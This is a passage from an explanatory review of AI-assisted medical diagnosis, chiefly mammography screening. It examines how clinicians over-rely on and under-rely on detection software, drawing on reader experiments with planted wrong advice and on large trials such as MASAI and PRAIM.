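Taylor and colleagues had looked for a difference between able and less able readers in the trial and found none. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, returned to the same data and allowed the effect of prompts to vary with both the reader's skill and the difficulty of the cancer. They began with two measures, both taken from readings without prompts:

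- difficulty of a cancer: *d* = the share of the 50 readers who missed it
- discriminating ability of a reader: *s* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random has an ability score of 0, and a reader who never errs scores 1. A reader with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 82% scores 0.57, the average in the trial. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The cancers varied more than the readers. Of the 60 cancers, 18 were recalled by all 50 readers, and a few were missed by almost all of them.

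The researchers then used logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict whether a given reader would recall a given cancer. They fitted one equation to the readings without prompts and another to the readings with them. Each equation could include the cancer's difficulty, the reader's ability, the squares and cubes of both, and products of the two. The products allowed the effect of difficulty to vary with the reader's ability. A computer procedure added or removed one term at a time and kept a term only if it improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty for added complexity.

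The estimated effect of the prompts is the difference between the two equations:

effect(*d*, *s*) = P(recall with prompts) − P(recall without prompts)

The largest estimated gain was for a slightly below-average reader (*s* = 0.51) and a fairly easy cancer (*d* = 0.28), where the probability of recall rose from 66% to 75%. The largest loss was for the best reader in the trial (*s* = 0.76) and a cancer that half of the readers missed, where the probability of recall fell from 74% to 51%.

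To check these estimates against the raw data, the researchers divided readers at an ability of 0.65 and cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, cutoffs they chose from a plot of the estimates. With prompts, the 44 less discriminating readers were slightly more sensitive on the 45 easier cancers, by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028), or about 32 more recalls in nearly 2,000 decisions. The six most discriminating readers were less sensitive on the 15 difficult cancers, by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257), or about 13 fewer recalls in 89 decisions.

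This finding is weaker than the confidence intervals suggest. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the effects lay, which makes the differences look larger and more certain than they are. Thirteen decisions by six people are also a small basis for conclusions about skilled readers in general.

Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for an unusually good result to do less well the next time. The researchers identified the six best readers from their results without prompts, and some of them were probably lucky as well as skilled. The six recalled 40% of the difficult cancers without prompts and about 26% with them, while the other readers recalled 29% without prompts. A lucky group's recall rate would fall in much the same way. Povyakalo and colleagues think this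 explanation unlikely, because readers' ability scores did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity. But the correlation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08), so this result does not rule out luck.

The 2008 analysis of individual spots gives the finding some further support. Alberdi and colleagues measured ability and difficulty across both sets of readings, which should remove most of this bias. They again found that correct prompts helped the less able readers, and they found signs of harm to the most able 10–20% on moderately difficult cancers. However, both analyses use data from the same trial. Their chapter also cites an experiment on spelling and grammar software by Galletta and colleagues, in which errors that the software failed to flag harmed skilled writers more than less skilled ones. Skilled people have more to lose when a tool misses a problem, because they are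 more likely to have caught it on their own.

This pattern contrasts with the electrocardiogram experiment in Brno, where wrong computer diagnoses seemed to mislead the less specialised doctors more. But the Brno researchers compared doctors by specialty, whereas discriminating ability is a measure of readers' results, not their training. When researchers have compared mammogram readers by training, the differences have been small. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, seven breast radiologists and 13 radiology residents read 100 sets of images. With software, sensitivity rose from 81.1% to 84.3% for the radiologists and from 75.4% to 78.0% for the residents.

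### When the reader and the tool fail together

A prompt can prevent a missed cancer only if the tool marks a cancer that the reader would have missed. The tool's benefit therefore depends on how often both miss the same cancer, which cannot be calculated from their average miss rates alone.

Strigini and colleagues give the missing term. For a particular cancer *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the tool fails to mark it and *h*(*x*) the probability that an unaided reader misses it. If the two work separately, the probability that both fail on that cancer is *m*(*x*) × *h*(*x*). The next step is to average this product over all cancers. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. So:

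P(both fail) = P(tool fails) × P(reader misses) + cov(*m*, *h*)

The covariance is zero if the cancers that are hard for the tool to detect are no harder than others for the reader. It is positive if the tool and the reader tend to miss the same cancers, and negative if each tends to detect the cancers the other misses.

In the British trial, the covariance between the readers' failures and the program's was strongly positive. Readers without prompts missed 24.7% of cancers and the program failed to mark 25.0%, so if these failures were unrelated, both would have failed on 6.2% of decisions. Both actually failed on 14.3%, a covariance of 8.1 percentage points. A tool with the same average accuracy but unrelated failures could have prevented readers from missing up to 18.5% of cancers, while the real program could have done so for only 10.5%. The choice of cases probably contributed to this.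 Human readers had already missed a third of the cancers at screening, and the program marked only nine of those 20, compared with 36 of the 40 that screening had caught.

Training can change the covariance as well as the reader's average. In this invented example, 100 women have cancer. Of their cancers, 80 are easy for the tool and 20 are hard. The tool fails on 10% of the easy cancers and 60% of the hard ones, which makes 20 failures in all. The table shows a reader before a change in training and after each of two possible changes, one that weakens the reader on the tool's easy cancers and one that does so on its hard cancers.

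| | Before | Weaker on the tool's easy cancers | Weaker on the tool's hard cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cancers the reader misses alone (of 80) | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Hard cancers the reader misses alone (of 20) | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| **All cancers the reader misses alone** | **18** | **26** | **26** |
| Joint misses if failures were unrelated | 3.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Addition from covariance | 1.2 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
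| **Joint misses** | **4.8** | **5.6** | **9.6** |

Either change makes the reader miss eight more cancers when working alone, so unaided sensitivity falls to 74% in both cases. But joint misses rise by less than one if the reader gets worse at cancers the tool usually marks, and they double if the reader gets worse at cancers it often fails to mark. Joint misses can rise even if unaided sensitivity stays the same. If the reader who got worse at the hard cancers also improved on the easy ones, missing four instead of 12, unaided sensitivity would return to its original 82%, but joint misses would still be 8.8.

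These figures are the fewest cancers the pair could miss. To miss so few, the reader would have to act on every correct prompt and never be reassured by the absence of one. The British readers did not act on every correct prompt, and they were sometimes reassured when none appeared.

Trainees who always work with prompts would get little practice at finding cancers without them, so never-skilling could leave them worse at detecting the cancers the tool tends to miss. The British trial could not test this because its readers were experienced and had not used such software before.

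Experience with the program may not solve the problem either. In their chapter, Alberdi and colleagues argue that readers learn to recognise a tool's failures mainly on cancers they can find by themselves, where they need its help least. On other cases, experience mostly teaches them that the tool is reliable. They suggest showing readers examples of wrong prompts during training, and perhaps adding invented cases with wrong prompts to their normal work. They also suggest that designers reduce the covariance from the tool's side by tuning the software to the cancers that people tend to miss, even if its average accuracy does not improve.

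### The software in ordinary screening

Later British studies tested this kind of software in screening clinics. Ridley (2005), in *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection*, reports that in a study of 6,111 women, the software increased a single reader's sensitivity by 1.3%, while a second human reader increased it by 8.2%. The software did better in a larger trial by Gilbert and colleagues (2008). The systematic review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reports that one reader with software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.9% of women, while two readers without it found 7.06 and recalled 3.4%. All the readers in Gilbert's trial had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 cases a year, so the trial does not show whether a less practised reader with software could do the same.

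American clinics adopted the software much faster. The US Food and Drug Administration first approved such a program for mammography in 1998. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* notes that public health insurance covered the software by 2002 and that radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms in 2008.

Fenton and colleagues (2007) carried out one of the largest studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary practice. Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* reports that it covered more than 429,000 mammograms from 222,000 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities installed the software during the study. Alberdi and colleagues report in their chapter that, with the software, radiologists recalled more healthy women and ordered more biopsies, but their sensitivity did not rise significantly and their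 overall accuracy fell. In the British trial, by contrast, false alarms stayed level. American radiologists may have responded differently to the prompts, or the facilities that bought the software may have differed in other ways.

Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied 323,973 women who had mammograms between 2003 and 2009, after radiologists had had more time to get used to the software. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* gives the sensitivity as 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and the specificity as 91.6% and 91.4%. The study found no benefit from the software, which was an older kind than the AI later tested in the Swedish MASAI trial. The study was not randomized, so the two-point difference in sensitivity does not prove that the software caused misses. The small difference also does not show that radiologists ignored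 the prompts, because gains on cancers the software marked could have offset losses on those it did not, as appears to have happened in the British trial.

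## Experiments that give readers deliberately wrong advice

In some experiments, researchers write the advice themselves and let clinicians believe it comes from a computer. The researchers can then choose how often the advice is wrong and for which patients, whereas studies of real diagnostic software are limited to the mistakes the software makes. A single session can also include more wrong advice than a clinician might see in months of ordinary work.

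### A fictitious AI for mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard code that runs mainly from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very probably cancer). The category helps doctors decide what to do next, such as whether to order a biopsy, but it is not a diagnosis. The supposed AI suggested a category for every mammogram and displayed a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image.

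The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the software. By a standard rule of probability, someone with no prior opinion of a source who sees it succeed ten times out of ten should estimate the chance of another success at 11 in 12, or 92%. The researchers then planted a wrong category on 12 of the remaining 40 mammograms, so the software was right on only 70% of them.

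The months of experience in this table come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The bias score measures how far radiologists followed suggestions that were too high.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average experience with mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 130 months |
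| Chose the correct category, suggestion right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Chose the correct category, suggestion wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Bias score, suggestion too high | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The three groups did about equally well when the software's suggestions were correct. All three did far worse when the suggestions were wrong, and the inexperienced radiologists then chose the correct category for only one mammogram in five. They do not seem to have noticed how often the software failed. According to Diagnostic Imaging, they rated its accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two out of ten.

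A suggested category that is too high can lead to a false alarm, and one that is too low can lead to a miss. Dratsch and colleagues report significant differences between groups only for suggestions that were too high, which inexperienced radiologists followed more than either of the other groups did. These results suggest that experience reduces the false alarms caused by wrong advice, but they are much weaker evidence that it reduces misses.

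The experiment also had no round without the AI, as the researchers acknowledged. The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. The missing baseline also makes it hard to compare the groups. For example, without any advice, the inexperienced radiologists might have rated 35% of those 12 mammograms correctly and the very experienced ones 80%. In that case, the wrong suggestions would have reduced both groups' correct ratings by the same proportion, about 43%. The very experienced radiologists would still have made fewer errors because they were better at reading mammograms, even though they were no better at resisting bad advice.

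### Experience and resistance to wrong advice

A Swedish experiment on ear infections included a round without advice. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care doctors. The participants had 30 seconds to classify each eardrum as normal, acutely infected or backed by fluid without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with made-up probabilities that they believed came from an AI. The highest probability was given to the correct diagnosis for 18 photographs and to a wrong one for the other three.

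On average, the fictitious AI increased accuracy from 64% to 75%. Participants missed fewer acute infections and raised slightly fewer false alarms for them. But on the three photographs with wrong advice, accuracy fell in every group.

| Correct diagnoses | Students | Up to 5 years' experience | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right: alone | 69% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| AI right: with AI | 83% | 81% | 83% | 87% |
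| AI wrong: alone | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| AI wrong: with AI | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| **Fall with wrong advice, in points** | **18** | **16** | **15** | **20** |

The most experienced doctors were still the most accurate when the AI was wrong, but their accuracy also fell the most, by 20 percentage points, because they had more correct answers to lose. As a share of unaided accuracy, they lost 36%, the same as doctors with six to ten years' experience, while students lost about half. Hedman and colleagues also counted how often participants abandoned a correct diagnosis after wrong advice. Going by their ratios, the most experienced doctors did so slightly less than half the time and the least experienced doctors slightly more than half.

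So the more experienced doctors gave better initial answers and were perhaps slightly less likely to abandon them after wrong advice. The evidence for the second difference is thin, because it comes from three photographs and 34 doctors with at least 11 years' experience. Participants also saw the second set immediately after the first, and some would have changed their answers without any advice.

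Experience made a clearer difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

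One of the AI's false marks in that experiment was on an infundibulum, a harmless widening where a small artery branches off. A reader who has seen many of these can look at the marked spot and dismiss it. When the tool marks nothing, even an expert has no particular spot to check and has to search the whole image as carefully as if the tool were off.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, found that wrong AI advice can mislead even experienced readers. They tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The AI was a real commercial product, but the researchers chose the 60 mammograms so that it was wrong on 28 of them. The readers judged the mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed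 that they also fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second in those cases, 0.44 compared with 0.47.

Readers unexpectedly raised fewer false alarms when the AI wrongly marked the mammograms of 14 healthy women. Their specificity rose from 21% without the AI's prompts to 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose mammogram carried three prompts, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious spot when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. The readers may have found the low scores reassuring.

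The readers recalled fewer women in both groups of cases, so some of the lost sensitivity may have come from a general reluctance to recall in the second round. All ten read without the AI first, so any effect of the AI is mixed with the effect of seeing the cases again. But sensitivity fell more on the missed cancers than false alarms fell among the wrongly marked women, which suggests that the absence of a prompt also mattered.

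In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) deliberately used a much worse tool to see how 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones would respond to it. The tool was an AI they had trained to find abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. It did well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. Twelve of the 21 showed no abnormality, so a program that always answered "normal" would have scored the same.

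Each participant judged three examinations alone, then with a heatmap, and then with the AI's yes-or-no answer. The AI's feedback improved accuracy except when it was wrong, and except among students looking at abnormal X-rays. Qualified radiographers made better use of the feedback on those X-rays, which fits the idea that experience protects against automation bias. But more than a third of the students were in their first year and may have known too little about X-rays to use even good advice. Both groups trusted the AI less at the end than at the start.

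### Experts who disregard good advice

A clinician can resist wrong advice by recognising that it is wrong or by paying little attention to any advice. Experiments that report only the response to wrong advice cannot distinguish between these explanations. Some studies that also report the response to correct advice suggest that experts more often pay little attention to any advice.

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied doctors looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and can become cancerous. Twenty-two endoscopists, four of them experts in the condition, judged 96 videos with and without a real AI that highlighted suspicious areas. The researchers did not plant the AI's errors. The table sorts the endoscopists' decisions by whether they had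 been right without the AI and whether the AI was right.

| Change after seeing the AI's output | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: corrected a wrong answer | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| AI right: abandoned a correct answer | 5 of 183 (3%) | 6 of 457 (1%) |
| AI wrong: abandoned a correct answer | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |

Experts gave up correct answers about as often as non-experts did when the AI was wrong. When it was right, experts were less likely than non-experts to correct their own mistakes and more likely to abandon correct answers that the AI supported. Of the changes that experts made when the AI was right, 5 of 21 were for the worse, compared with 6 of 76 for non-experts. Roser and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.042).

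They attribute this to algorithm aversion and to experts' greater confidence in their own judgement. That explains why an expert would keep a wrong answer despite good advice, but it is a weaker explanation for why an expert who already agreed with the AI would change to a wrong answer. Only 11 such changes occurred in the whole experiment, so chance could account for much of the pattern. The finding that experts were reluctant to accept corrections is more credible because it rests on more decisions.

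A larger experiment on skin cancer had a similar result. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing an AI's advice. The researchers controlled whether the advice was correct. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

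The AI's advice led those dermatologists to correct 139 wrong answers and to change 82 correct answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 57 in more than 5,000 decisions, or about one percentage point. The main problem was under-reliance, and the more experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less. An experiment that counted only wrong advice would miss this problem and make them look well protected.

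Whether such independence helps patients depends on who is usually right when the clinician and the tool disagree. The AI was right in 71% of disagreements in the skin experiment and 77% in the Barrett's experiment. A doctor who ignored it in every disagreement would have made more errors than one who always deferred to it. Roser and colleagues estimate that following the AI blindly would have led to correct assessments in around 16% more cases, but that figure leaves out the cases in which endoscopists were right to overrule it. With those cases included, accuracy would have risen by 11 points, from about 74% to 85%.

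If experience makes clinicians discount good and bad advice alike, it should help them when a tool is poor and hurt them when it is good. Years in practice would then be a weak predictor of who benefits. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that experience did not reliably predict how AI affected radiologists. Experiments that plant many errors will tend to favour experienced readers, because discounting advice helps more often when the tool is often wrong.

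### Explanations as a safeguard

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists several remedies Dratsch suggested for automation bias. Developers could show how confident the system is, hospitals could teach users how it reasons, and users could be made to feel accountable for their decisions. Displaying probabilities is not enough on its own, since the fictitious AI in the Swedish ear experiment displayed them and still misled doctors.

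Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explaining an AI's predictions helps clinicians make diagnoses. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes the experiment, which involved clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians read short cases about patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They were right 73% of the time on two cases without AI. On other cases, they saw predictions from a standard AI or from one that the researchers had made systematically biased. Some clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

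| Clinicians' accuracy (73% without AI) | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, nearly four times as much as the standard predictions raised it. Adding explanations reduced that loss by only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Explanations added 1.5 points with the standard AI, and they should have helped far more with the biased AI if they had exposed its mistakes.

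Such an explanation helps only if the clinician can tell a good reason from a bad one. Two thirds of the participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographic characteristics, so many would not have known what to look for. An editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope pointed out that deferring to the same AI may benefit the patients for whom it works well and harm those for whom it does not.

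### Learning from patients' outcomes

Clinicians might still discover that a tool is unreliable by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians, who made treatment decisions rather than diagnoses. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and half "lowly sensitive". The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not predict who would benefit, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

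In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Drug works: average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
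| Drug useless: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Drug useless: average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

When the drug worked, physicians withheld it from almost half of the patients with the less favourable label, who would have benefited just as much. When the drug was useless, they still rated it at least moderately effective. An earlier experiment by the same group produced the same pattern in members of the public, so medical training does not seem to have prevented the mistake. In the first experiment, the physicians' general attitude to AI and their view of this system's reliability did not significantly predict how often they gave the drug.

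The physicians' choices limited what they could learn. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show clearly that patients did as well without the drug. The average physician treated 11 of the "lowly sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, which allowed a much better comparison, but still rated the drug at 47 for that group.

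Vinas and colleagues consider whether the physicians acted sensibly. Physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing about the disease or whether anyone had validated the AI. That could justify following the labels at first, but it is a weaker defence of the final ratings, because by then the physicians had seen 60 outcomes.

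Real patients come with a history, other illnesses and test results, any of which could alert a doctor to a wrong label. But the experiment also made learning easier than it is in practice, because it showed each outcome immediately. A radiologist who sends home a woman with cancer may not learn of the missed cancer for years, if at all.

### From planted errors to practice

Planting errors makes it possible to establish cause. If researchers decide at random which cases receive wrong advice, the difficulty of the cases cannot explain why clinicians do worse on them. The method also suits comparisons between displays, such as a prediction with and without an explanation. It cannot show how many patients a tool harms, which depends on how often the tool is wrong. If a share *e* of its suggestions is wrong, then:

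accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy with right suggestions + *e* × accuracy with wrong suggestions

At the 30% error rate in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, this gives an accuracy of 61.7% for inexperienced radiologists and 71.3% for very experienced ones. The inexperienced group would have done better, at 70%, by copying every suggestion. With a tool that was wrong 2% of the time, accuracy would be 78.5% and 81.6%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 9.6 percentage points to 3.1.

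This calculation assumes that clinicians respond to a wrong suggestion the same way no matter how rare wrong suggestions are, but they may well check a tool less when it is more reliable. On the other hand, a radiologist at work can often compare earlier images or ask a colleague, and knows that a mistake will affect a real patient.

Real errors also fall on different patients than planted errors do. In the Barrett's experiment, where the AI made its own mistakes, endoscopists working alone were right in 73% of decisions when the AI was right and 45% when it was wrong. As in the British mammogram trial, the tool and the people tended to fail on the same cases, so there were fewer correct answers that the AI's errors could change. The Swedish researchers' three wrong diagnoses also happened to fall on harder photographs, where unaided accuracy was 41%, compared with 67% on the others. Researchers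 who plant errors on easy cases may overstate the harm from typical mistakes, or understate it if the advice is so obviously wrong that nobody would follow it.

A real tool's mistakes may also come with warning signs that invented ones lack. Roser and colleagues found that the AI's highlighting had stayed steadily on the screen in 82.2% of the cases in which endoscopists changed a wrong answer to a right one, but in only 37.5% of those in which they changed a right answer to a wrong one. An attentive user could learn to be wary of a flickering highlight, but would get no such clue from a made-up category that looks exactly like a correct one.

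The mix of patients is also unrealistic, as in most reader studies, and this shifts readers' thresholds. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a Swedish experiment on AI and mammograms, used equal numbers of women with and without cancer. Sánchez therefore treats results from simulated reading as hypotheses to test.

A large effect in an experiment can mean few extra missed cancers in screening, as a rough calculation with the British eye-tracking results shows. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, that the AI misses six of these cancers, and that readers' sensitivity on those six falls by 32 points, as in the experiment. The readers would then miss about two more cancers. To offset that, the AI would have to help them find two more of the other 54, an improvement of about four points.

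## AI triage of mammograms in the Swedish MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared the gains and losses from AI triage across a whole screening pathway. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

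### The pathway

The trial used Transpara, a commercial AI program that scores each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious masses and calcifications. According to the trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists could see the scores and marks. They were to recall any woman whose examination was in the top 1% for risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

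The older prompting software only added marks to the films. Transpara's scores also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram and how readily they recalled the woman. The trial tested all three together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) counted 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. That is 1.15 readings per woman with AI and 2.07 without it.

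### Interval cancers

Researchers cannot tell straight away which cancers screening has missed, because women with normal mammograms go home without further tests. They therefore count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. In MASAI, researchers followed every woman for at least two years.

An interval cancer can occur without a reader's mistake, because some cancers do not show up on a mammogram and others grow after it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31.1%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. A count of interval cancers also leaves out any missed cancer that causes no symptoms before the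 next screening round finds it.

Even so, the rate of interval cancers is a better measure of a programme's value than the number of cancers it finds, because that number can rise through overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are often aggressive, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that their rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer.

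### No worse on one measure, better on others

The table combines results from Hernström and colleagues with the final analysis in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026). False alarms are recalls minus cancers found.

| | AI group | Standard group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No worse, within a 20% margin |
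| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Better |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Better |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | No detectable difference |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | No detectable difference |

The main analysis was a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than an agreed margin. Before the trial, the researchers agreed to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the reduced workload. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The AI pathway passed the test because the upper limit of that interval is below 1.20.

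To show that AI reduced interval cancers, the upper limit of the confidence interval would have had to be below 1.00. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The 12% reduction, which news reports often presented as an established benefit, amounts to 11 fewer women with interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*, quotes the researchers' caution that the trial "was not powered to show superiority". The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but these comparisons were only descriptive.

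The test also allows a larger rise in readers' mistakes than the 20% margin suggests. If the Swiss proportion applied in Sweden, about 29 of the standard group's 93 interval cancers would have been visible at screening. If an 18% rise in all interval cancers came entirely from visible ones, readers would miss 58% more visible cancers. The best estimate is a decrease in interval cancers, but the trial does not rule out a sizeable increase in avoidable misses.

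The evidence that the AI pathway found more cancers is much stronger. The AI group had 338 detected cancers and the standard group had 262, a 29% increase after allowing for group size (confidence interval 9% to 51%). Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of them never would.

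The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Researchers calculated sensitivity as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so most of the 65 additional known cancers in the AI group would probably have gone undetected for at least two years under standard screening. Finding them raises sensitivity whether it saves a woman's life or leads to treatment she did not need. With the same 82 interval cancers but only 355 cancers in total, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 76.9%, a gain of three percentage points instead of nearly seven.

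Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The next screening round should help assess overdiagnosis, because if the AI pathway mainly found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group in that round.

### How a better total can hide automation bias

The trial's results do not contradict the experiments with planted errors, because the AI gives most cancers a high score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian screening, tested the version of Transpara used in MASAI. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers.

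If those percentages applied to the 355 cancers in MASAI's standard group, about 270 would have scored 10 and 85 lower. The two radiologists would have missed about 42 of the high-scoring cancers and 51 of the low-scoring ones. The other two columns of this table are invented to show two ways an AI pathway could reduce the total missed to 82.

| Cancers missed | Two readers, no AI | AI, readers search as before | AI, readers defer to low scores |
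|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring (of 270) | 42 | 31 | 14 |
| Low-scoring (of 85) | 51 | 51 | 68 |
| **All (of 355)** | **93** | **82** | **82** |

In the last column, radiologists find 17 of the 85 low-scoring cancers, half as many as two readers find without AI. The pathway still misses fewer cancers overall because the score and the marks help radiologists find more of the high-scoring cancers, which are much more numerous.

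Researchers cannot tell from the total number of interval cancers which of these columns is closer to what happened in Sweden. They need to know how often radiologists in each group found low-scoring cancers, but the AI did not score the standard group's mammograms when they were read. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that her team is now running the AI on those mammograms. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible.

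If radiologists in the AI group missed more cancers on mammograms with low AI scores, automation bias would be only one possible reason. Those mammograms also had one reader instead of two, and a single reader would probably miss more cancers even without seeing a score. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to hide the score from some of the radiologists who read alone.

### PRAIM and the radiologists who chose when to use AI

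PRAIM, a larger German study, has some data on examinations that AI classified as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose for each examination whether to use software made by Vara, which employs some of the researchers.

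The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, a little over half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read the mammogram without any marks. If they judged it unsuspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues argue that this order limits automation bias because the radiologist searches the image before seeing the alert. They acknowledge that automation bias from the "normal" tag may make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women.

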